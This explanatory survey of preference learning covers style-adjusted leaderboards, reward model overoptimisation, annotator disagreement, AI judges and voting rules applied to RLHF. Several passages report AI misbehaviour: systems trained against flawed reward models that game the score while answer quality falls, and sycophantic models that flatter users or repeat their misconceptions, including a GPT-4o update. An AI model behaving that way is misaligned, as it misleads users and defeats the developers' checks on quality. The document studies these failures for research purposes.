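*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models on answers altered to add features such as jargon or vagueness. The models favoured jargon and vagueness much more often than people did, so these preferences came at least partly from how the models generalised. The gap was smallest for structured formatting, at about 15%. For sycophantic answers, the models' preferences resembled people's, which suggests that a more accurate model of human choices would not remove this bias.

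One way to separate style from content is to include style in the Bradley-Terry model. LMSYS (2024), the group then running Chatbot Arena, did this with four features: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. In simplified form,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + γ₄x₄).

Here s is the strength of the language model that wrote the answer. Each x is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The fit can separate a model's strength from the effects of style because a model's answers vary in style from one prompt to the next. If models win more often when their answer is longer, the fit attributes that part of their success to length.

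Suppose model A beats model B in 62% of votes. Without style terms, A's lead is ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49. If A usually writes longer answers and the length term accounts for 0.40 of this lead, 0.09 remains. The fit then predicts that A would win 52% of votes between answers of equal length.

This works only if length is not a proxy for another quality. If A's longer answers win because they explain more, the length term includes the effect of the explanation. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also adjusts for emojis and positive or negative tone. LMArena acknowledges that this analysis is observational and that a positive tone may accompany better answers.

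The adjustment is also wrong if users want the style itself. A recipe is easier to follow as numbered steps than as a paragraph. If 62% of people prefer one model's recipe for this reason, a style-adjusted score could rate the two models as equal even though the one that numbers its steps is more useful. The adjusted score estimates which model would win if both used the same style, not which one people should use. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time, although a user may reasonably prefer a faster model.

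A single length term also averages over different tasks, such as recipes and photo captions, and over people who like answers of different lengths, so it would be a poor guide for the user who only wanted the date the Berlin Wall fell.

The designers of AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat models, originally did not control for length and style because people had similar biases. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that the consequences became apparent when the test was used as a leaderboard. A bias that seems tolerable in a test can become more harmful when developers optimise for the test.

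### When a rising score means worse answers

Suppose the true quality of an answer with L paragraphs is 4L − L², so two paragraphs are best. Annotators only compare one-paragraph answers with two-paragraph answers, and correctly prefer the longer ones. A preference model fitted to their choices learns the score 2 + L.

| Paragraphs | True quality | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
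| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 |

The preference model ranks every pair in its dataset correctly, but a system trained to maximise the model's score will still write four paragraphs or more. This is overoptimisation, in which quality improves at first and then falls while the score keeps rising.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its judgements. This let them keep measuring "true" quality as they optimised against the smaller models. That quality rose at first and then fell, as in the example.

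Optimising against a flawed preference model doesn't always make a system's answers worse. Sharma and colleagues examined the preference model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. As reinforcement learning continued, the system tailored its feedback more to what users liked and repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers used the same preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer of the users' mistakes.

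In a harder test, they had the preference model choose among answers from a model told to agree convincingly with users' misconceptions. On the most difficult misconceptions, the answer it picked from 4,096 was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The preference model reduced sycophancy, but by much less than the ideal judge did.

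Developers can reduce overoptimisation by keeping the system close to its starting model or by collecting comparisons of its new answers. In the example, a few comparisons between two-paragraph and four-paragraph answers would expose the mistake. More data of the same kind would not have fixed the GPT-4o update if users really did approve of the flattering answers, because even a perfect prediction of their approval would have rewarded those answers.

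### Experts, later ratings and written principles

Experts noticed a problem with GPT-4o that did not show up in the user trial. But experts are expensive, and the experiment with programmers shows that they can miss errors when they only read an answer. Having evaluators run code or look up sources may help more than hiring better-qualified ones. When Sharma and colleagues kept crowd workers from checking facts online, the workers chose the truthful answer less reliably as misconceptions became harder to refute.

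Asking users to rate an answer again later could help when its faults take time to appear. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides indirect evidence from thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users' value judgements or actions had actually become distorted, but above average when users had come to hold distorted beliefs about reality. Later ratings may therefore capture regret but miss errors that users still believe. For the same reason, the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who became surer that they were right might keep rating the advice highly.

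Developers can also write down what a good answer should do and train a model to judge by those principles. Sharma and colleagues got less sycophantic choices from Claude 2's preference model by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored. But the wording of the principles matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The Llama model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a version trained with criteria that suppressed these values. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

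Principles also need tests. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

### The charge of paternalism

All these remedies let someone other than the user decide what a good answer is, so critics can reasonably call them paternalistic. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood may be what some of them wanted. The people who worked with Naveed and Fain's objective assistant were less satisfied, and their finished emails were not detectably better.

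The objection is weakest where a choice depends on a factual mistake. A patient who picks the wrong translation still wants to take the tablets correctly, so overruling the choice serves that aim. Naveed and Fain also cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI.

It is stronger for advice about a quarrel, where the alternative to the user's judgement may be that of Reddit users or the developer. OpenAI concedes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". One compromise is to let users choose the tone while the developer sets standards for accuracy. Cheng and colleagues' results give this some support, because whether the AI's style was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.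 But tone and accuracy may be hard to separate in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training language models to be warmer could make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

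## Why annotators disagree

Annotators disagree for two main reasons. The first is error, where a person misreads something, is tired or has no firm opinion, and would answer differently on another day. The second is that people want different things, so they disagree even when each consistently picks the answer that serves them best. More judgements or a better task can reduce the effect of error. If annotators really want different things, the developer has to decide whose preference the system should follow.

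### Telling error from difference

Suppose 70% of annotators pick the short answer about the Berlin Wall and 30% pick the long one. This split could arise because each annotator has a 70% chance of picking the short answer, or because 70% of annotators always pick the short answer and the other 30% always pick the long one.

| | Everyone wavers | People hold opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices for the short answer | 70% | 70% |
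| Two different people agree | 58% | 58% |
| One person repeats their own choice | 58% | 100% |

Only the last row differs. To fill it in, a developer has to record who made each choice and ask the same people again.

The same comparison works for mixtures of error and difference. Let p be one person's chance of picking the short answer, and m the average of p over everyone. Two different people agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². One person asked twice gives the same answer with a probability equal to the average of p² + (1 − p)². Subtracting gives

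self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × variance of p.

If everyone has the same p, the gap is zero. In the group with opposite preferences, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the gap is 42 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that people don't remember their earlier answers, since memory would make them look more consistent than they are. It also counts a stable mistake as a difference, as when an annotator who believes the Wall fell in 1990 rejects the correct date every time. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues instead call a label an error if the annotator's reason for it was invalid. They use two rounds of annotation to separate errors from valid variation in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

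### What happens when researchers ask again

Researchers rarely ask annotators the same question twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of these were about machine translation. Most of the papers that gave enough detail reported repeating the items in the same session, when annotators may still remember their answers.

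The researchers then ran their own test, in which sixteen crowd workers labelled the same items twice, two weeks apart. There were 50 items for each of four tasks: spotting offensive language, judging sentiment, natural language inference and deciding whether an expression refers to something. On average, two workers disagreed on 33.3% of items, and a worker disagreed with their own earlier label on 25.8%. By the formula above, which extends to more than two labels, stable differences between workers account for only 7.5 of the 33.3 percentage points.

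These were hard cases because the researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed. The gap was larger for natural language inference (14.0 points) than for offensive language (6.1 points), although researchers usually consider offensiveness more subjective.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two rates to sort individual items. Items on which people disagreed with each other but stayed consistent would be subjective, and items on which they also contradicted themselves would be ambiguous or difficult. To check this, two researchers labelled each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relationship with the agreement rates (p = 0.26). The two researchers also often disagreed with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. Comparing the rates can estimate how much error a dataset contains, but it has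 not yet proved reliable for classifying individual items.

In a smaller test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer drew on facts about the participant and the other did not. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

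Each person judged answers to their own questions, so differences between people can't explain these reversals. The researchers then tested their preference model only on strong preferences. That is sensible, but with 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, a gap of this size between the two groups could easily be chance.

### What agreement rates compare

Reported agreement rates for dialogue data are often hard to compare, because some measure agreement between annotators and others measure agreement between annotators and researchers. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual range in earlier work at 60–75%, citing the papers on InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant among others, but a range like this doesn't show which kind of agreement was measured. Two annotators who agree probably share a standard, whereas an annotator who agrees with a researcher has applied the researcher's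 standard. Ten annotators who all prefer long answers would agree perfectly with one another but might hardly ever agree with a researcher who prefers short ones.

| Who is compared | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A user with the same user three days later | Answers to the user's own questions | 68.0% |
| Annotator with annotator (Jin and colleagues) | 300 pairs of Chinese answers | 76.7–80.0% |
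| Annotator with annotator (MultiPref) | 10,000 pairs of answers | kappa 0.27 |
| Annotator with annotator (HelpSteer2) | 12,000 pairs of answers | kappa 0.39 |
| Annotator with AI model (Jin and colleagues) | The same 300 pairs | 74.3–90.3% |

Jin and colleagues' annotators were three doctoral students in the same field, which may have helped them agree. The figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more than small ones, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages.

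### Pairs that divide annotators

The kappas for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from the one that collected Community Alignment. Developers usually publish one combined label per pair, and the original HelpSteer2 release left out pairs with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained and released the individual judgements.

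In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers and stated whether the better one was significantly or slightly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer for helpfulness from one to five. The researchers treated a one-point difference between two answers as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They called preferences diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a significant preference. Preferences diverged in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

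The 39% doesn't by itself show that people want different things. Suppose four annotators share the same preference but each picks the other answer by mistake 10% of the time. The chance of at least one vote on each side is

1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴ ≈ 34%.

Requiring more than a slight preference would remove some of these splits, but error could still produce many of them. When annotators significantly prefer opposite answers, the disagreement is harder to explain as carelessness.

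The researchers read a sample of 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of the annotators' disagreement. In the table, MP stands for MultiPref and HS for HelpSteer2.

| Cause | Example | MP | HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Told to act as a database server, one answer describes the server and the other displays a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer takes 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
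| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat explained with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Asked about physically disciplining a pet, one answer rejects the idea and the other suggests methods | 16% | 0% |
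| Capabilities | Given a garbled sum, one answer says it can't be evaluated and the other tries to interpret it | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One answer helps design a game about overthrowing the US government and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise that Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | Asked for an algorithm in number theory, one answer recommends a method for finding primes | 14% | 24% |

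The percentages add up to about 160 in each dataset because many disagreements had more than one cause. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's data on harmlessness, which helps explain why disagreements about safety and refusals were much more common in MultiPref.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and that few are simple noise. The list makes this plausible, since people could easily hold steady views on length and format. But the researchers did not ask the annotators to judge the pairs again. Someone with no settled view about length might prefer a 356-word response one day and a 53-word response the next, and the list would still show length as the cause.

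The researchers also inferred these causes from their own reading of the pairs. Three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new examples from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 for choosing exactly the same set of causes. So they applied the list in similar ways, but the annotators may have had other reasons for disagreeing. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) compared reasons drawn from annotators' own explanations with those that linguists had assigned to the same kind of disagreement in natural language inference, and found a poor match, with an alpha of 0.30. Even annotators who gave the same label had understood the text differently in about 13% of cases.

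### Why one score hides the division

Developers often combine several judgements by majority vote. Votes of three to one and four to none produce the same training label, so the model is not trained to treat them differently. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by training Bradley-Terry models on the two datasets and measuring how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other in new pairs, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference.

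In MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed, 0.80 where they diverged, and 0.66 where most called the pair a tie. It could therefore recognize ties to some extent but had learned almost nothing about which answers divided people. Training on every individual vote lowered confidence overall (to 0.67 on agreed pairs), but confidence on divided pairs was still similar to that on agreed ones.

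Even a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model can't separate a divided pair from a close call, because the same gap between scores fits both.

The alternative model predicts a range of scores for each answer, described by an average and a spread. The difference between two answers' scores therefore also has an average and a spread. If one annotator's difference falls between −0.5 and 0.5, the model counts it as a tie. Between 0.5 and 1.5 it counts as a slight preference for the first answer, and above 1.5 as a significant one. Negative differences work the same way for the second answer. Training adjusts the averages and spreads so that the predicted share of each judgement matches the share of annotators who gave it.

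Suppose the average difference is 0.5 in favour of the first answer. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that only about 2% of people significantly prefer the first answer and almost nobody significantly prefers the second. With the same average but a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 31% and 16%, so the group is divided.

To test this, the researchers measured how often each model ranked a random pair of answers that annotators disagreed on as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5. In MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and the model with a spread scored 0.615. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 0.482 and 0.582, and a related model that predicted how many annotators would give each rating from one to five scored 0.648. The models with a spread also predicted which answer people preferred as well as the ordinary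 ones did, at 66.4% and 68.4%. They are still weak detectors of disagreement, since a score of 0.615 means ranking nearly four in ten of these comparisons wrongly.

### Negation, relative clauses and severity in translation

Careful annotators can disagree about a translation when its wording is ambiguous, even if the original is clear. "Nicht alle Patienten vertragen diese Tabletten" means that some patients don't tolerate the tablets. If a system writes "All patients do not tolerate these tablets", one annotator may read this as "none of them do" and mark a serious error. Another may read it as "not all of them do" and mark only clumsy wording. Both understand the German, and each would probably mark the sentence the same way a week later.

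Relative clauses cause a similar problem. In "die Schwester des Patienten, die in Berlin wohnt", the feminine pronoun shows that the sister lives in Berlin. The English translation "the sister of the patient who lives in Berlin" could mean that the patient lives there. Annotators who notice the ambiguity may still disagree about where the error is, or whether there is one. One might highlight "who", another the whole clause, and a third might decide that the context makes the meaning clear enough. There is less room for disagreement about a mistake in a single word, such as a wrong number.

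Annotators can also agree on the location and type of an error but not on its severity. This affects the translation's score, because a major error lowers it more than a minor one. An annotator who imagines a patient reading the sentence might call the mistake about the tablets major, while one who imagines a curious reader might call it minor. The guidelines could settle this by specifying the intended reader.

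Part of the disagreement still comes from plain inconsistency. In the experiments by Song and colleagues and by Kreutzer and colleagues, annotators often contradicted themselves.

### Why AI judges agree with one another

Jin and colleagues also had six language models judge the 300 pairs of Chinese answers. Any two of the models agreed with each other 89.6–96.0% of the time, while the three students agreed with one another about 78% of the time on average.

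The models and the students did slightly different tasks. Each model scored both answers for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then scored them again in reverse order, and the researchers averaged the results. The students chose an answer or declared a tie. Averaging reduces random error, and shared criteria remove some differences of opinion, so the students might also have agreed more if they had followed the models' procedure.

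Two of the students agreed with every model more often than with either of the other students. A judge, like a preference model, can achieve this just by predicting the majority's answer, so the models need not have better judgement.

High agreement can also come from a shared bias. Suppose two judges always pick the longer answer, and the longer answer is correct half the time. They agree on every pair and are right on 50% of them. Two other judges are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. They agree on only

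0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

of pairs, although they are far more accurate. Language models trained on similar text and similar preference data may well share their mistakes, and counting their votes separately then adds little evidence.

Consistency over time is also weak evidence that a judge is right. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but strongly favoured answers in one position. Qwen chose the answer in that position about 69% of the time when every pair appeared in both orders. The researchers had set the models' randomness as low as possible, so a biased model would naturally repeat its bias.

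On MT-Bench, judges that matched people's choices about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.70 if the judge and the people each picked the first answer half the time. The 85% figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa appears to include them, so the judges were probably also bad at recognising ties.

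Diverging Preferences also found that, in MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner for 73.8% of the pairs on which people diverged, almost the same as the 73.1% for pairs on which they agreed. When people were divided over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge chose the answer that complied 68.4% of the time and the refusal 18.4%. A developer who relied on this judge would therefore get a decision without learning that people disagreed.

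### When to resolve a disagreement and when to keep it

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that variation in people's labels is useful information that researchers should not discard. Combining labels into one assumes a single right answer, which often doesn't exist in language. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, add that a majority vote can hide minority views and outvote experts. But their survey also lists unclear guidelines, fatigue and badly designed forms among the causes of disagreement. Differences that exist only because an instruction was ambiguous are not worth preserving.

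The case for resolving disagreement is clearest on factual questions. If three annotators think the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and one thinks it fell in 1990, the developer should look up the date rather than take a vote, since most annotators may have missed the same mistake. The benefit of a more capable AI judge is also easy to see on questions with a correct answer. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, Norman and colleagues' judges had kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. On MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences, the range was only 0.38 to 0.51, perhaps because disagreement among the people limited how well any judge could do.

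Clearer guidelines are the right remedy when annotators are answering different questions. The guidelines can specify who will read a translation, what counts as a major error, or how to treat a request with two possible meanings. When both readings of a request are reasonable, as with the one about the database server, a developer could also train the system to ask which one the user wants.

Guidelines can also raise agreement by preventing annotators from expressing real differences in preference. A rule that the more detailed of two accurate answers must win would do this for the Berlin Wall question. Developers should therefore keep individual judgements about length, format, level of detail and taste, along with an identifier for each annotator. If they keep only the majority label, they can't later find out whether the minority was careless or consistently wanted something else.

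Refusals don't fit neatly into either group. A developer may need a single rule about dangerous requests even though people disagree about it, and annotators can learn to apply that rule consistently. Their agreement would show that they understood the rule. To find out how many of them accept it, the developer could record their own opinions separately.

Some close calls arise because an annotator likes both options about equally. A person who slightly prefers one wedding toast today and the other on Thursday may have made no mistake and have no lasting preference. Discussing the choice until everyone agrees would create a preference that nobody had, and treating each choice as a distinct point of view would exaggerate the difference. A tie is the most accurate label in these cases.

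## One ranking from many people, or several

Suppose a developer asks annotators to rank three accurate answers to the question of when the Berlin Wall fell. Answer A gives only the date, B adds a sentence about why the border opened that night, and C adds four paragraphs of history. Of the annotators, 55% want as little text as possible and always rank the answers A, B, C. The other 45% want some context and always rank them B, C, A.

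| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A beats both B and C, but B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. If the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair and fits a Bradley-Terry model, the scores are about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that 63% of people would prefer B to A, although only 45% do. A system trained on these scores would learn to write answers like B.

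If the developer removes C, only the 55 to 45 vote between A and B remains, so A comes first even though nobody has changed their mind about either answer. When people differ, an answer's score therefore depends partly on which other answers the developer included.

### Why the fit follows the average win rate

Ranking options by average win rate is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry fitting follows this rule when the preference model lacks information that affects people's judgements, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions or a passing mood. They call this missing information "hidden context".

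Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, no small change to an answer's score can reduce the loss. For an answer y, this requires

average of σ(r_y − r_z) = average of P(y preferred to z),

where both averages run over the other answers z. The left side is the win rate that the model predicts for y, and the right side is its real win rate. In the example, the model predicts that A will win 37% of the time against B and 73% against C, which average to the correct 55%. If every answer also counts as tying with itself, all the answers face the same opponents. The predicted average then rises with the answer's score, so the answer with the higher average win rate must have the higher score.

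The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, two candidates drawn independently from the same set, and a score for each answer that can take any value. It also assumes that the developer fits the scores to individual choices. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers first reduce those choices to a majority verdict for each pair. This produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the example, Copeland's rule puts A first, so a step that a developer may regard as routine data cleaning changes the winner.

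Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order usually matches the order of people's average valuations if the hidden differences act like the same random noise on every answer. The two orders can differ when a minority has much more at stake. In their invented example, a college admissions chatbot learns from students, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who benefit and minus one point to each of the other 80%, its average value is 1.2 points, but it loses the vote 80 to 20.

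The Borda count also gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. If the 55% who want brevity pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, the average win rates would become 55% for A, 45% for B and 50% for C, and A would win. A single annotator can do little to change the result this way, but an organised group might do more.

### Objections from voting theory

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use voting research to choose the rule for combining people's judgements. In their example with 23 voters and three options, three well-known rules each pick a different winner. The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, picks A. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so ranked pairs ignores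 the narrowest of these majorities and picks B.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can meet all five of these conditions: (1) accept any set of individual rankings, (2) always produce a complete and consistent collective ranking, (3) respect unanimous preferences, (4) decide between two options solely by how people rank those two, and (5) avoid making one person a dictator. The Borda count fails the fourth condition, so removing C can reverse the order of A and B. Conitzer and colleagues explain that most acceptable rules relax this condition in some way. The dependence on C is therefore a weak argument against the Borda count in particular.

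This dependence is worse when a language model writes the candidates, because it often gives the same answer several times in different words. Suppose the candidates in the example include eight paraphrases of A, and people split evenly among its nine versions. Each version of A then wins 51% of its comparisons on average, while B wins 50.5%, so A comes first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours. The developer still has to define "near", and so decide whether one extra sentence makes B a different answer from A.

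When each answer has its own score, Bradley-Terry fitting preserves unanimous preferences, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has a higher average win rate. This can fail when a reward model computes scores from an answer's features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied models that multiply fixed features by learned weights and add up the results. They proved that fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss can put one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second. It can also miss a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even if the model could produce that ranking.

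The failure occurs because the same weights determine every score. If most of the loss comes from other comparisons, the weights that fit those best may reverse the order of the pair everyone agreed on. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids both failures by using head-to-head majorities and treating unanimous preferences as binding. They also proved that any rule for such models that uses only the majority winner of each pair must sometimes violate unanimity.

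These are constructed cases with complete rankings from every annotator, so they don't show how often real reward models contradict a preference that all annotators share. Developers also usually train the features along with the weights, although Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the result to more flexible models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model, on both synthetic and real preference data.

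### What comparisons can't reveal

Choosing between A and B requires knowing how much people care, which rankings don't record. Both sets of values in this table (on a scale from 0 to 10) produce the rankings in the example.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: the 55% | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| First case: the 45% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| First case: average | 5.5 | 9.45 | 5 |
| Second case: the 55% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
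| Second case: the 45% | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Second case: average | 9.1 | 5.05 | 4.05 |

B is much better on average in the first case, and A is in the second. The developer could never find out which case is real by collecting more data of the same kind.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much value this can cost. They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model,

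P(x preferred to y) = σ(k × (value of x − value of y)),

where k is the same for everyone. A larger k means that people choose the answer they value more with fewer exceptions. The developer has unlimited comparisons for one prompt and a fixed set of candidates. Distortion is the highest average value that a system could have achieved, divided by the average value it does achieve, in the worst possible population.

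They proved that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)).

This is 1.08 for k = 1 and 2.53 for k = 5. At k = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, but a developer still can't guarantee more than about 39% of the achievable value.

In the kind of population the proof uses, about 20% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The first answer is therefore worth 0.20 on average and each of the others only 0.08. But with k = 5, every pair of answers splits the population's choices 50–50, so a developer can only guess from the comparisons which answer has the highest average value.

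Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee than the best possible one. Even with no limit on how far training can move the system from its starting model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least roughly k when k is large. When the system has to stay close to its starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. This can happen if most comparisons involve an answer that the system is hardly allowed to write, because the fitted reward model is then less accurate on the answers it can write. Under the same assumptions, DPO has the same problem. Gölz and colleagues also apply their results to Arena's leaderboard, where the top-ranked model may be much less useful on average than another.

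An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It uses a model that predicts the winner of each pair instead of scores, and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. If three answers beat one another in a cycle with equal majorities, the system gives each a third of the time. In the example, A beats both of its rivals, so the system always gives A.

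That choice is better in the second case in the table but much worse in the first. The guarantee concerns the worst possible population, and the analysis does not estimate how much RLHF loses with real annotators.

### The defence of compromise

Everyone in the example ranks B first or second, while 45% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable answers like B over answers that a narrower majority loves and others dislike. If the developer can't find out how strongly people feel, choosing an answer that nobody minds is a reasonable precaution.

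It can also be the fairer choice when the averages are equal. In another of their examples, one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2. Someone who multiplies people's values instead of adding them would prefer the first, because 2 × 2 = 4 but 3 × 1 = 3.

The usual objection to a single ranking is that compromise produces bland answers. Half the people asking for a wedding toast may prefer a funny one to one that offends nobody, and each of them needs only one toast. A medicine's package leaflet has to compromise between short and complete instructions because the manufacturer prints the same text for every patient. A chat assistant writes a new answer each time, so its developer has to explain why one compromise should serve everyone.

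### A range of scores for each answer

The smallest change to ordinary training is to predict a range of scores. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, the model gives each answer an average m and a standard deviation s. For a preferred output w and a rejected output l, the loss is

−log Φ((m_w − m_l) / √(s_w² + s_l²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A second version estimates how likely an answer is to have each of several fixed scores. Both need only ordinary comparisons, without the annotators' identities.

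A cautious developer can then compare answers by a low percentile, such as the first, instead of by their averages. An answer with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 has a first percentile of about −0.3. An answer with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a first percentile of about 0.5, so the developer picks the second answer despite its lower average.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference data, in which some annotators were asked to pick the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They hid these instructions from the preference model. They then measured how often the model gave the higher score to the harmful reply to a jailbreak, and how often it gave the higher score to the more helpful reply to a harmless request. The last two rows of the table use the version with fixed scores.

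| Preference model | Prefers the harmful reply | Recognises the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit came entirely from the caution, since the new model did worse than the ordinary one when judged by its average. The hidden difference in these human comparisons was in the instructions people were given, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles people who want different things. The similar model in *Diverging Preferences* was tested on that harder task and detected pairs that people disagreed on only somewhat better than chance.

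Choosing by the low end of the range favours compromise more strongly than the Borda count does. An answer that 1% of people strongly dislike could lose to one that nobody particularly likes.

### Separate scores or answers for groups

A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can fit a separate preference model for each group. One way to combine them is to train the system to raise the lowest group's average score:

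maximise the minimum, over groups g, of the average of r_g(y).

*Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues) as an example of training for the worst-served group instead of the population average. With the values in the table above, this rule would pick B in the first case, where B's lower value is 9, and A in the second, where A's lower value is 8.

This rule needs enough comparisons from every group and scores that mean the same thing in each group, which comparisons don't provide. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves its Bradley-Terry fit unchanged but can change which group appears worst off. The developer could measure each group's gain over the current system's answers, but a group whose members often waver will still show smaller gains than a more decisive group that benefits equally.

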